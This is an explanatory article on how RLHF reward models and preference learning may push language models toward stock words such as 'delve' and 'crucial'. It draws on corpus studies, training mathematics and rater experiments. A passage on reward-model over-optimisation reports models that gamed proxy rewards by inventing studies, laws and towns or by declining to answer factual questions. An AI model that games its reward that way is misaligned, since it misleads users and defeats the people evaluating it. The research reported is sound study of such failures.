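# How RLHF reward models may push language models toward particular stock vocabulary

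## What the stock words are and how assistants are trained

Large language models are programs that write text one small piece at a time, each time choosing among likely continuations of the text so far. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini run on these models. Their English is fluent, but it contains *stock vocabulary*, which means words and short phrases that a language model uses much more often than people writing the same kind of text. Examples include "delve", "intricate", "underscore" and "nuanced".

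One explanation for the stock words is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this part of training, developers collect judgements about which of two answers is better, train a second model (the reward model) on those judgements, and then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. If the judgements or the scores favour certain words even slightly, the assistant may end up using them constantly. Other explanations are that the words come from elsewhere in training.

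### How large the excess is

Much of the evidence on the size of the effect is indirect, and comes from scientific abstracts, where a good deal of assistants' output ends up. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, counted words in 15.1 million English-language abstracts published between 2010 and 2024 and listed in PubMed, the index of biomedical literature. For each word and each year they computed the share of abstracts that contain the word at least once. They then estimated what that share would have been in 2024 had ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, never appeared. The forecast is deliberately simple:

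expected share in 2024 = share in 2022 + 2 × max(share in 2022 − share in 2021, 0)

A word that appeared in 0.10% of abstracts in 2021 and 0.12% in 2022 therefore has an expected share of 0.16% in 2024. The forecast excludes 2023 because ChatGPT may already have affected that year's abstracts. For a word whose share was falling, the formula repeats the 2022 value, so it underestimates any excess.

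A word's excess use can be measured as the ratio of its observed share of abstracts to its expected share, or as the gap between the two. Rare words stand out by ratio. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, "underscores" in 13.8 times as many, and "showcasing" in 10.7 times as many. Common words cannot have a large ratio, but they stand out by the gap. "Potential" was 5.2 percentage points above its expected share, "findings" 4.1 and "crucial" 3.7.

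Vocabulary shifts every year, so a large ratio is not remarkable by itself. "Zika", for example, reached 40 times its expected share in 2017. But from 2013 to 2019 no word exceeded its expected share by more than one percentage point. Kobak and colleagues counted the words above a fixed threshold of excess and found 190 in 2021, at the height of the pandemic, and 454 in 2024. The pandemic words were nearly all content words, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir", while the 2024 words were nearly all style words. No event in biomedicine explains the rise of a word like "showcasing", which is the main reason for attributing the change to language models.

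The same gaps give a minimum for the number of abstracts affected. If the share of abstracts containing "potential" is 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, and nothing else caused the increase, then at least 5.2% of abstracts went through a language model. Pooling words raises the minimum. The share of abstracts containing at least one of 291 rarer style words was 13.6 points higher than expected. For a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial", "comprehensive", "insights" and "notably", the excess was 13.4 points. The average, 13.5% of 2024 abstracts, replaces an earlier estimate of 10%, which Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) reported in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* using data ending in June 2024.

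More recent work puts the true figure far above that minimum. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, a preprint of August 2026, begin from a small piece of algebra. Let s be the share of papers that went through a language model, h the share of human-written papers that contain a given word, and m the share of model-edited papers that contain it. The observed share q is a mixture of the two:

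q = (1 − s)h + sm, and so s = (q − h) / (m − h)

Let q be the share of all papers that contain a word, h the share of human-written papers that do, m the share of model-edited papers that do, and s the share of papers edited by a model. The gap q − h equals s only if every model-edited paper contains the word and no human-written paper does. Otherwise it is too small. Since m cannot exceed 1, s must be at least (q − h) / (1 − h), which is a tighter bound. In December 2025, for instance, 50% of abstracts contained "these", against an expected 33%. That 17-point gap is about a quarter of the 67% of abstracts expected not to contain the word, so at least a quarter of the abstracts had gone through a model. Holzwarth and colleagues then chose sets of marker words large enough that almost every model-edited text should contain at least one, and treated the bound as an estimate. They applied it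 to some 1.2 million open-access papers.

| Share of papers with signs of model-assisted writing | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 52% | 77% | 89% |

The full-paper figures run higher because a trace in any section counts.

These estimates are less certain than the older minimum because they depend on h, the rate at which people would have used the words unaided, three years after the last year with clean data. The same researchers compared countries using a fixed set of 251 words. In 2022, 83% of papers contained at least one of these words, and in 2025 95% did, which gave an estimate of 68%. Because h is so high, small errors in it change the estimate considerably. If the human share had risen to 88% without language models, the same formula would give about 58%. Holzwarth and colleagues regard such drift as smaller and slower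 than the effect of direct editing, and they note that over 70% of respondents to a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley reported using language models for help with writing. The order of magnitude therefore seems reliable, though the exact percentage does not.

Neither method measures how strongly a model favours a word. The share of affected papers depends on that preference, but also on how many authors use the model and how much of its wording they keep. The rise in the share of abstracts from 31% to 53% in a year is therefore not evidence that the models' own vocabulary became more skewed.

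### Which words, and how the list changes

Kobak and colleagues counted 379 excess style words in 2024, of which 66% were verbs and 14% adjectives. The verbs include "underscore", "showcase" and "delve", and the adjectives are often evaluative, such as "crucial", "pivotal", "comprehensive" and "intricate". Connectives and sentence adverbs, such as "additionally", "furthermore" and "notably", make up a smaller group. Most of these words fit a paper on any subject. Writers use them to present a finding as important or a treatment as thorough, and can usually delete them without withdrawing a claim. This may be why Holzwarth and colleagues found the strongest traces in discussion sections, at 68% of 255-word passages in December 2025, and the weakest in methods sections, at 32%. They attribute the difference to how often authors use a model. Some of the difference may also arise because writers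 rarely need words like "pivotal" to describe a laboratory protocol.

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 "focal words" that had become more common in published abstracts and were also more common in abstracts written by ChatGPT-3.5 than in human abstracts for the same papers. They made the second comparison because a rise in published abstracts does not by itself prove that a model overuses a word. The stock words also tend to appear together. Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, found that of the 37,534 full-text papers from 2024 in their collection that contain "delve", 59.3% also contain "underscore". One would expect this clustering if a single source supplied the whole vocabulary at once, and it is harder to explain as a series of unconnected fashions.

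The list is somewhat different outside biomedicine. Pew Research Center's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked*, an analysis of 490,000 English-language web pages, tracks "crucial", "delve" and "underscore", but also "tapestry", "testament", "vibrant" and "boasts", which few medical abstracts would use. Some words have also become less common. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), which compares original texts with model-assisted paraphrases, 45% of the significant changes in word frequency over time were decreases. "Ensure" and "utilize" are among the words that rose. Stock vocabulary partly replaces plainer words. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) reports a steady decline of "is" and "are" in the abstracts of arXiv, the preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science.

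The list also changes over time. Geng and Trotta tracked arXiv abstracts month by month up to December 2024. "Delve" and "intricate" peaked in early 2024 and began to fall from April, while "significant" and "additionally" kept rising. Other researchers had attributed the fall of "delve" to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, but Geng and Trotta argue that the fall began too early for that. They think authors began removing the conspicuous words after two widely read studies named them in March and April, and left the inconspicuous ones alone. The dates support their explanation of how the decline began, though a new model could have contributed later. A word can disappear from abstracts while the model keeps producing it. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o-mini to avoid "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" and "showcasing" while revising abstracts, the four words became rarer but did not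 vanish.

Models also differ from one another. In an interview for the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, the linguist Karolina Rudnicka described a comparison of texts about diabetes by ChatGPT and Gemini. The two sets differed about as distinctly as texts by two human authors would. ChatGPT's texts were more formal and tended to use "glucose", while Gemini's tended to use "blood sugar". An explanation of stock vocabulary must therefore account for a tendency that many models share while allowing particular words to vary by developer and year.

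The question here is why language models produce the stock words, given that they learned English from people who did not write this way. The answer lies in their training, and does not depend on whether people now use the words because of AI. On that separate question, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) examined 22.1 million words of unscripted speech from science and technology podcasts. It found a moderate but significant increase in these words after 2022, with no consistent change in their synonyms, but leaves open whether exposure to AI caused the increase.

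### From predicting text to answering questions

An assistant goes through several stages of training, and each offers its own opportunity for a word to gain ground.

In *pretraining*, the first stage, developers train a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of existing text. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible token, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a *base model*, whose word frequencies within each genre roughly match those of its training text. A base model is of little use as an assistant because it continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions. Given one question, it may well produce five more, as if continuing an exam paper.

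*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) applies the same next-token training to a much smaller collection of example conversations. People wrote some of the answers in these collections, and other language models wrote many of the rest. The model learns to imitate the answers without any rating of which are better, so it picks up habits that are common in them. If "crucial" appears in a fifth of the example answers, it will tend to appear in about a fifth of the model's answers to similar prompts.

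*Preference learning* trains the model on judgements instead of examples. The fine-tuned model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a *rater*, a person paid by the developer or a contractor, picks the one they think is best. The Reuters Institute describes this as repetitive and poorly paid work, which companies often outsource to the Global South. Raters judge each answer as a whole. If a rater chooses an answer because it is correct, the data records a preference for the whole answer, including its wording, without showing which features led to the choice.

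The *reward model* turns such verdicts into a score. It is usually a language model that developers have modified so that, given a prompt and an answer, it outputs a single number r. To fit it they use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

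Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 1.1. The sigmoid of the difference, 0.4, is about 0.60, so the model predicts that raters would choose A in about 60 comparisons out of 100. If the rater chose B, training raises B's score relative to A's. Training repeats this kind of adjustment over many pairs until the predictions fit the raters' choices about as well as they can. Only the difference between the scores affects the prediction, so adding 10 to both would leave it at 0.60. A word that occurs equally in both answers therefore receives no credit from the comparison, but a word that occurs more often in the chosen answers can receive credit whether or not any rater noticed it.

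*Reinforcement learning* then puts the scores to work. The assistant writes answers to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. No human being reads most of these answers. Left unchecked, the process would drift toward whatever text the reward model happens to score highest, including text that no rater would want, and so developers subtract a penalty for moving too far from the model that the stage began with:

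objective = average of r(answer) − β × KL

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer)) over the trained model's own answers, where π is the probability under the model in training and π_ref the probability under the starting model. The number β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as probable as before loses 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23 points of reward. Training favors the change if the answer's extra score is larger than that. The smaller β is, the further minor differences in reward can move the model's writing from its starting point.

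*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which a group at Stanford introduced in 2023, trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces the score r(answer) with β × log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer)). Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model, π_ref. Because DPO has no separate scoring model that could develop its own quirks, any stock vocabulary that grows under it has to come from the pairs or from the way the language model generalises from them.

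A model that has been through these stages is called an *instruct model*. Developers often repeat the stages several times. In recent models, they also add reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming tasks, where the reward comes from an automatic check of the result, so word choice hardly affects it.

Many of the preference labels used in RLHF now come from language models, because human judgements are slow and expensive. In 2022 Anthropic described one such method, "constitutional AI", in which a model compares two answers against a list of written principles and its choices serve as the labels for harmlessness. UltraFeedback, a public dataset from 2023 that many open models have trained on, consists of answers to about 64,000 prompts with ratings by GPT-4. A model that judges answers has itself been through fine-tuning and preference learning. If its judgements favour words like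 "crucial" and "comprehensive", the next model learns to favour them too, without any person having expressed that preference.

The stock words do not appear to come from pretraining. Juzek and Ward found that the words they studied were far more frequent in abstracts by ChatGPT-3.5 than in arXiv abstracts, Wikipedia or a corpus made up largely of news. The comparison is limited because OpenAI has not disclosed what ChatGPT was trained on. Still, for pretraining to explain the words, that data would have to include a very large body of text in which people use "delve" as often as ChatGPT does, and that text would have to be very unlike every collection anyone has examined. The architecture of these networks does not seem to explain the words either, because even if it favoured some words over others, we would still not know why it favoured these.

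That leaves three possible sources in the later stages of training. Human raters may slightly prefer answers that contain the words, in which case training passes on and amplifies a real human taste. The reward model may score the words higher than the raters' judgments warrant, because the words often appear in good answers without making them better. Or the words may come from the texts that the language model imitated in supervised fine-tuning, in which case it already used them before anyone compared two answers.

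## How a small preference becomes a large change in word frequency

Two of these possible sources, the raters and the reward model, affect word choice through the reward. Raters are unlikely to care much about the word "crucial". At most they may choose answers that contain it slightly more often than chance, yet assistants use some stock words many times as often as people do. An explanation based on either source must therefore show how a slight preference becomes a large change in frequency, and the training objective provides a way for this to happen.

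### The optimum of the training objective

Reinforcement learning raises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. To see where this would end if training succeeded completely, take two possible answers to the same prompt, A and B, and move a tiny amount of probability from B to A. For each unit of probability moved, the objective changes by

r(A) − r(B) − β × [log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B))]

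If this quantity is positive, the move is an improvement, and if it is negative, the opposite move is. At the optimum it must be zero for every pair of answers, so

π(A)/π(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

or, for a single answer y,

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it on their own.

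The step from answers to words is short. Suppose that the reward is s(y) for everything else about the answer, plus a bonus δ (delta) if the answer contains a certain word. Add up π(y) over all answers with the word, and separately over all answers without it. Every term in the sum for answers with the word has an extra factor of exp(δ/β). If s is independent of the word in the starting model's answers, then exp(s/β) has the same average in both groups and cancels when one sum is divided by the other. This leaves

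odds of the word after training = odds before × exp(δ/β)

where the odds are the share of answers with the word divided by the share without it. Because β is usually well below 1, dividing by it enlarges δ, and the exponential enlarges the result again.

DPO has the same optimum. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, obtained its substitute for the reward score by solving the formula for π(y) for r(y):

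r(y) = β × log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β × log Z

For a given prompt, log Z is the same for every answer, so it cancels when two answers are compared, leaving the score that DPO uses. Suppose two answers differ only in one word, and raters choose the one with the word 52.4% of the time. For a perfect fit, β times the change in log odds between the two answers must equal ln(0.524/0.476), which is the same multiplication as before.

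### What a 52.4% preference could do

The figure of 52.4% comes from Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, who asked people to choose between abstracts with more and fewer stock words. It corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.096. If a single word earned this whole gap, and 1% of the starting model's answers contained the word, the optimum would look like this:

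| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers with the word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.6% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 6.5% |
| 0.02 | 122 | 55% |

Raters chose the version with the word at odds of 1.10 to 1. The optimum multiplies the starting model's odds of producing that version by 1.10 raised to the power 1/β, which is the tenth power at β = 0.1 and the fiftieth at β = 0.02. At β = 1, a model that started out equally likely to produce either version would end up producing the one with the word 52.4% of the time, the same rate at which raters chose it.

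*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the standard objective can distort the proportions of human preferences even when the reward model represents them perfectly. Without a KL penalty, if 51% of raters prefer one answer, the optimal model always gives that answer. Stopping training early reduces the distortion but does not remove it, because the target itself is wrong. The paper proposes replacing the KL term with one that rewards varied output, which cut the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41% in experiments on two models. A model can therefore overuse a word even if the reward model correctly judged what raters wanted. The same exponent also sharpens any other preference in the reward, including a preference for text to which a base model assigns high probability.

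Running the calculation backwards gives the preference needed to produce an observed increase in frequency. The 28-fold excess of "delves" in abstracts understates how strongly the models favored the word, since many abstracts had not been through a model. For a rare word, multiplying the share by 28 is nearly the same as multiplying the odds by 28, which takes a reward gap of 0.33 at β = 0.1 (a 58% preference) or 0.17 at β = 0.05 (a 54% preference). These preferences are not absurd for one word, but they are larger than 52.4%.

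The table illustrates a mechanism and does not estimate what happened to any real assistant. The abstracts in the experiment differed in many words, so no single word accounted for the whole gap. If ten words shared it equally, each would have a δ of 0.0096, and its odds would rise by a factor of only 1.2 at β = 0.05 and 1.6 at β = 0.02.

The right value of β is also unknown. Juzek and Ward note that all the major companies obscure the details of their human-feedback procedures. Even a published β would be hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β.

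Training also stops short of the optimum. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 1.7-billion-parameter language models that had already been through reinforcement learning and trained them for another 200 steps with reward models altered to give more or less credit for features such as headings and lists. At the optimum, each feature would respond to the change in reward with a coefficient of 1/β, which was 200 in these runs, but the fitted coefficients were between 41 and 49. By the same formula, reducing β from 0.01 to 0.0025 should have quadrupled the response, but the level at which it settled rose by a factor of only 1.9.

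Wang and colleagues divided their rewards by a standard deviation of 2.16 and set β to 0.005. With those settings, a gap of 0.096 would multiply a word's odds by about 7,000 at the optimum, but the measured coefficients imply a factor of roughly six to nine. These coefficients come from formatting and length in one small model, so they may not apply to words. Still, they suggest that the formula's largest multiples are unrealistic and that an increase of several times is plausible. Missing the optimum does not always mean a smaller change, however. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that when β is small and the model cannot represent the optimum, training may concentrate the model's probability on a few high-scoring outputs.

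The remaining assumption, that the rest of the reward is independent of the word, is probably the least realistic. Wang and colleagues compared two ways of forecasting how a feature would change. The first used the drop in the reward model's score when they deleted the feature from an answer. The second used the covariance between the feature and the whole change in reward, which measures how much the two rise and fall together among answers to the same prompt. Deletion explained 50% of the changes, and covariance explained 82%. For length, the figures were 7% and 84%. The reward for whatever tends to accompany a feature can thus matter as much as the reward for the feature itself.

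A word could become more common without raising the score itself. Suppose "crucial" has no effect on the score but appears in 5% of long answers and 1% of short ones, and long answers score higher. As training makes answers longer, the word becomes more common. At the exact optimum, however, this effect could not push it above 5% of answers, because long answers that contain the word score no higher than those that don't, whereas a word that raises the score itself does not have this limit.

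### Raters who disagree

Developers pool the choices of many raters and fit one reward model to all of them, without identifying who made which choice. When raters disagree about a striking phrase, the fitted model can give a bland one a higher reward. In a constructed example, half the raters value a vivid phrase at +1 relative to a neutral one, and the other half value it at −1.5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first group chooses the vivid phrase 73.1% of the time and the second group chooses it 18.2% of the time. The pooled rate is 45.7%, so the fitted reward is higher for the neutral phrase by ln(0.543/0.457), or about 0.17. At β = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of the neutral phrase by about 5.7.

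The direction of this result depends on the values chosen. Dislike is stronger than liking here, so a simple average would also favour the neutral phrase. With values of +1 and −1, the pooled rate would be 50%. The example shows that divided opinion can lead to a one-sided habit, not that pooling itself favours neutral wording.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove a more general result in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They study preference learning with *hidden context*, meaning anything that influences a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. They prove that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by *Borda count*, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that raters prefer it to each of the alternatives. The strength of a rater's preference affects the ranking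 only through these probabilities. In their example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Comparisons train the chatbot to mention the grant less, even though low-income students benefit far more from the information than other users benefit from its omission.

Borda counts can favour neutral wording even when nobody's dislikes are stronger than their likes. Another constructed case has two vivid phrases, a neutral one and a clumsy one. Half the raters rank their favourite vivid phrase first, then the neutral phrase, then the clumsy one, and the other vivid phrase last. The other half swap the two vivid phrases. Each vivid phrase wins half of its comparisons. Nobody ranks the neutral phrase first, but it ties with both vivid phrases and always beats the clumsy one, so it wins two thirds of its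 comparisons. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to all these choices scores the neutral phrase about 0.53 above either vivid phrase.

Pooling raters' preferences does not always favour neutral wording. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda counts tend to give too little weight to very strong likes and dislikes. If 60% of raters valued a vivid phrase at +1 and 40% at −1.6, its average value would be slightly negative, yet raters would choose it 50.6% of the time and the fitted reward would favour it. They also prove that when disagreement is spread the same way for every answer, the learned ranking matches the ranking by raters' average values. Neutral wording gains only if it divides raters less than vivid wording does. This seems plausible for words such as "comprehensive", which fit almost any subject and give few people a reason to object, but it is an assumption about raters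 that the theorem does not prove.

### When the score rises and quality does not

A reward model is an estimate from a limited number of comparisons, though the calculations so far treat the reward as a correct summary of what raters chose. The exponential amplifies the errors in that estimate along with what it gets right. This leads to *over-optimisation*, where the score keeps rising after the quality it stands for has stopped improving.

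Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the measurements that later work builds on. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of the raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and tracked the gold score as they went. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

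gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

with constants a and b that depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. The KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, and had about the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

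They also offer a simple model of part of the gap. If the proxy score equals true quality plus unrelated noise, then selecting high-scoring answers selects partly for noise, in proportion to the noise's share of the variance. An undeserved bonus for "crucial" would be a small part of that noise. But this kind of noise can only slow the improvement in quality, not reverse it, so something else must have caused quality to fall.

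The experiment could have missed the overuse of stock vocabulary because its gold judge was itself a reward model. If the gold judge and the proxy both scored responses higher for using a word, the word's spread would have looked like a real improvement.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a ceiling on the true gain from optimisation. The ceiling grows with the square root of K or log M, whichever is smaller, where K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify raising K by only about 2.3. A developer who lets the language model move further than that risks optimising the reward model's errors. Experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters fitted this rule closely.

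The fall in gold score that Gao and colleagues saw may be less typical than a plateau. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models with β at 0.005 and found that the gold score levelled off. Between 41% and 66% of the rise in proxy score was not matched by a rise in gold score. The behaviour that earned this unmatched reward depended on the reward model, even though all the reward models had learned from the same preference data. Language models trained against a proxy built on Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba, invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests. Those trained against a proxy built on Meta's Llama instead left most factual questions unanswered. Such differences could explain why favourite words vary between developers.

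Another of their results is more relevant to vocabulary. Both proxies scored answers that adopted a user's mistaken suggestion about the same as answers that did not, while the gold models scored the mistaken answers much lower. Adopting mistaken suggestions did not become more common during training. If words behave similarly, "crucial" will become more common only when the word, or something that accompanies it, raises the score, and not merely because the reward model fails to penalise it.

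Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve from Gao and colleagues also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Smaller models, and models held closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. The presence of a familiar word is at least as simple a feature as length. Collecting new judgements and retraining the reward model slows over-optimisation, but according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), each further round brings a smaller gain.

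### One score for a whole answer

Nothing in an answer's single score indicates which of its words earned it. The simplest form of the training update, which the textbook account in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies to language models, is

update = (r(answer) − baseline) × sum over all tokens of the gradient of log π(token)

Training compares an answer's score with a baseline, which is a typical score for the prompt, such as the average over other sampled answers. Each token in the answer has a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model to make that token more probable in its context. If the answer beats the baseline, the update multiplies every token's gradient by the same positive factor, so the word "crucial" receives the same credit as the correct fact beside it.

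Much of this misplaced credit cancels out over many answers, because a word that appears equally often in good and bad answers gets pushed down as often as up. The effect that remains depends on the covariance between the word and the score, the same quantity that predicted the changes in formatting and length. Coarse credit therefore favours words that accompany high scores, whether or not they cause them. To separate the two cases, training needs thorough answers without "crucial" and shallow answers with it. A model produces few of either if thoroughness and "crucial" nearly always appear together in its answers. The word may also spread to short answers, because the same network writes both, and its frequency could then exceed the limit that holds at the exact optimum.

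DPO has a similar ambiguity. *T-REG* (2024) points out that DPO implicitly divides an answer's reward among its tokens, giving each token β × log(π(token)/π_ref(token)). But the raters' choice constrains only the totals for the two answers, so many divisions among the tokens fit that choice. The language model's existing tendencies help determine which division training reaches.

Researchers have proposed several ways of assigning credit more finely. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) estimates how much replacing each token with a blank would lower the reward, and weights the update accordingly. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides an answer's reward among its sentences and then among their tokens. When several rewards apply at once, *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) directs each one mainly to the tokens relevant to it. Such methods could stop a word from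 sharing the credit for a good argument around it. They would not help if the reward model scores answers higher for containing "crucial", because more accurate credit would then reinforce the word faster.

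## The view that human raters favour the words

Juzek and Ward make the fullest case for raters as the source, in two papers. They propose that a rater comparing two answers leans very slightly toward the one with words like "intricate" or "nuanced". Someone skimming unfamiliar text may take such words as a sign of quality because the words are quicker to notice than a mistake in the content. The preference would be too slight to show in any one judgement, but training would multiply it. In the 2024 paper, they reached this explanation mainly by looking for other causes and not finding them. In the August 2025 paper, they tried to measure the preference itself.

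### Looking for other causes

In the 2024 paper, Juzek and Ward used 26.7 million PubMed abstracts to compare each word's frequency in 2020 with its frequency in early 2024, and found about 7,300 significant increases. Starting with the largest percentage increases, they removed words that events could explain, such as "omicron" and "metaverse", until they had 50 with no obvious explanation. Some of these had no connection with language models. "Mash", for instance, had become ten times as common, but ChatGPT does not overuse it. To find which words ChatGPT does overuse, they had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise each of 10,000 abstracts from 2020 in a couple of sentences and then write a new abstract from the summary. Of the 50 words, 21 were significantly more frequent in the new abstracts than in the originals, and these became the focal words.

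"Delves" occurs about 0.3 times per million words in PubMed abstracts and 183 times per million in abstracts written by ChatGPT-3.5. GPT-4o-mini, working from the same summaries, used "delves" only 23 times per million, but it used "underscore" 1,365 times per million, compared with 18 for ChatGPT-3.5.

Juzek and Ward then considered possible causes of the excess, including the pretraining text, the example conversations used in fine-tuning, the network's architecture, and algorithms such as the one that splits text into tokens. They also considered human feedback, and the possibility that a request for scientific writing primes the model to use these words. They found no evidence that training data, architecture or algorithms were responsible, or that the words came from any regional variety of English.

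This is weaker than it sounds, because Juzek and Ward could not vary the architecture or the algorithms one at a time. The collections they searched for the words (arXiv, Wikipedia, news) also contain no example conversations, so the search provides little evidence about fine-tuning data. They themselves suspect that training data and model choices have some influence.

Juzek and Ward's positive evidence in the 2024 paper comes from Meta's Llama models, which have a base version and an instruct version, called "Chat", with the same architecture. They gave both versions the human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites, and measured what they call per-word entropy. They interpret a higher value as more surprise.

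| Per-word entropy, base → chat | Human abstracts | ChatGPT abstracts | Extra fall for ChatGPT abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 1.616 → 1.051 | 1.633 → 0.886 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 1.862 → 1.174 | 1.928 → 1.165 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 1.854 → 1.731 | 1.838 → 1.653 | 0.06 |

In all three cases the value fell further for ChatGPT's abstracts than for human ones. Something in the later training had apparently made such text more expected, which is consistent with preference learning favouring the focal words.

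These numbers may not measure surprise, however. The usual measure averages −log p over the words of a text, where p is the probability the model gave each word. The published formula averages −p × log p. A word with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprise of 6.9 but would add only 0.007 to the sum being averaged, so an unexpected "delves" would barely affect the result. The formula also could not easily produce an average of 1.6, because −p × log p never exceeds 0.37 with natural logarithms or 0.53 with base-2 logarithms. To reach that average, a typical word would have to consist of three or more tokens.

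The values look more like the entropy of the model's predictions, summed over every possible next token. If so, they measure how confident the model was in its prediction, regardless of which token actually came next in the text. Chat models tend to be more confident than base models. They were even more confident on ChatGPT's prose, but that prose differs from human prose in much more than 21 words, as Juzek and Ward acknowledge.

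### Two rating experiments

For the 2024 paper, Juzek and Ward tested raters' preferences more directly by asking people to choose between two versions of an abstract. They recruited 201 people in India through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote both versions of each abstract, one of which had to contain at least three focal words and the other none. Participants also saw distractor pairs, in which neither version contained the words. After exclusions, 607 ratings of 30 test pairs remained, or about 20 per pair.

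Overall, participants slightly preferred the versions without the focal words, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.17). In half the pairs, the version with focal words had "delve" in its first sentence, and participants chose the version without them about 58% of the time. In the other half, they chose the version with focal words about 52% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance at this sample size. Juzek and Ward decided on this split only after noticing how often ChatGPT opened with "delve". They suspect that some participants already associated the word with AI.

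Another problem with the materials is that a participant could reject a sentence without having any opinion on the word ChatGPT was told to use. When ChatGPT is told to use "surpasses" in an abstract where nothing surpasses anything, it has to force the word in. One printed example, an abstract on spinal injuries, includes the claim that its findings "surpass previous knowledge".

The 2025 study avoided this by using words that a model had chosen freely. Juzek and Ward took 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020, cut each in half, and had Llama 3.2-3B Base and Llama 3.2-3B Instruct continue from the first half. GPT-4o removed any commentary the models had added. This produced over two million words from each model, which Juzek and Ward compared word by word. They call the whole family of preference methods, including RLHF and DPO, "learning from human feedback" (LHF), and they gave each word an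 LHF-Score:

LHF-Score = (rate in Instruct − rate in Base) / rate in Base × 100 / 1000

A word's score is the percentage increase in its frequency from Base to Instruct, divided by a thousand. A word that Instruct uses ten times as often as Base scores 0.9. A text's score is the sum of its words' scores, counting a repeated word each time it appears.

| Word | Base, per million words | Instruct, per million words | LHF-Score |
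|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 8.3 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 2.8 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 2.6 |
| secondly | 6.1 | 103.4 | 1.6 |
| necessitate | 0.6 | 9.6 | 1.5 |

The method found 28 of the 32 words that Juzek and Ward had collected from the literature. Of the 814 words that Instruct used significantly more than Base, 813 were also more frequent in Instruct's text than in the second halves written by the human authors. "Radar" is on the list because a few of the sampled abstracts were about radar and Instruct continued on that subject. *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (Juzek, Ming and Hernandez, 2026) has since removed manual checking from the search.

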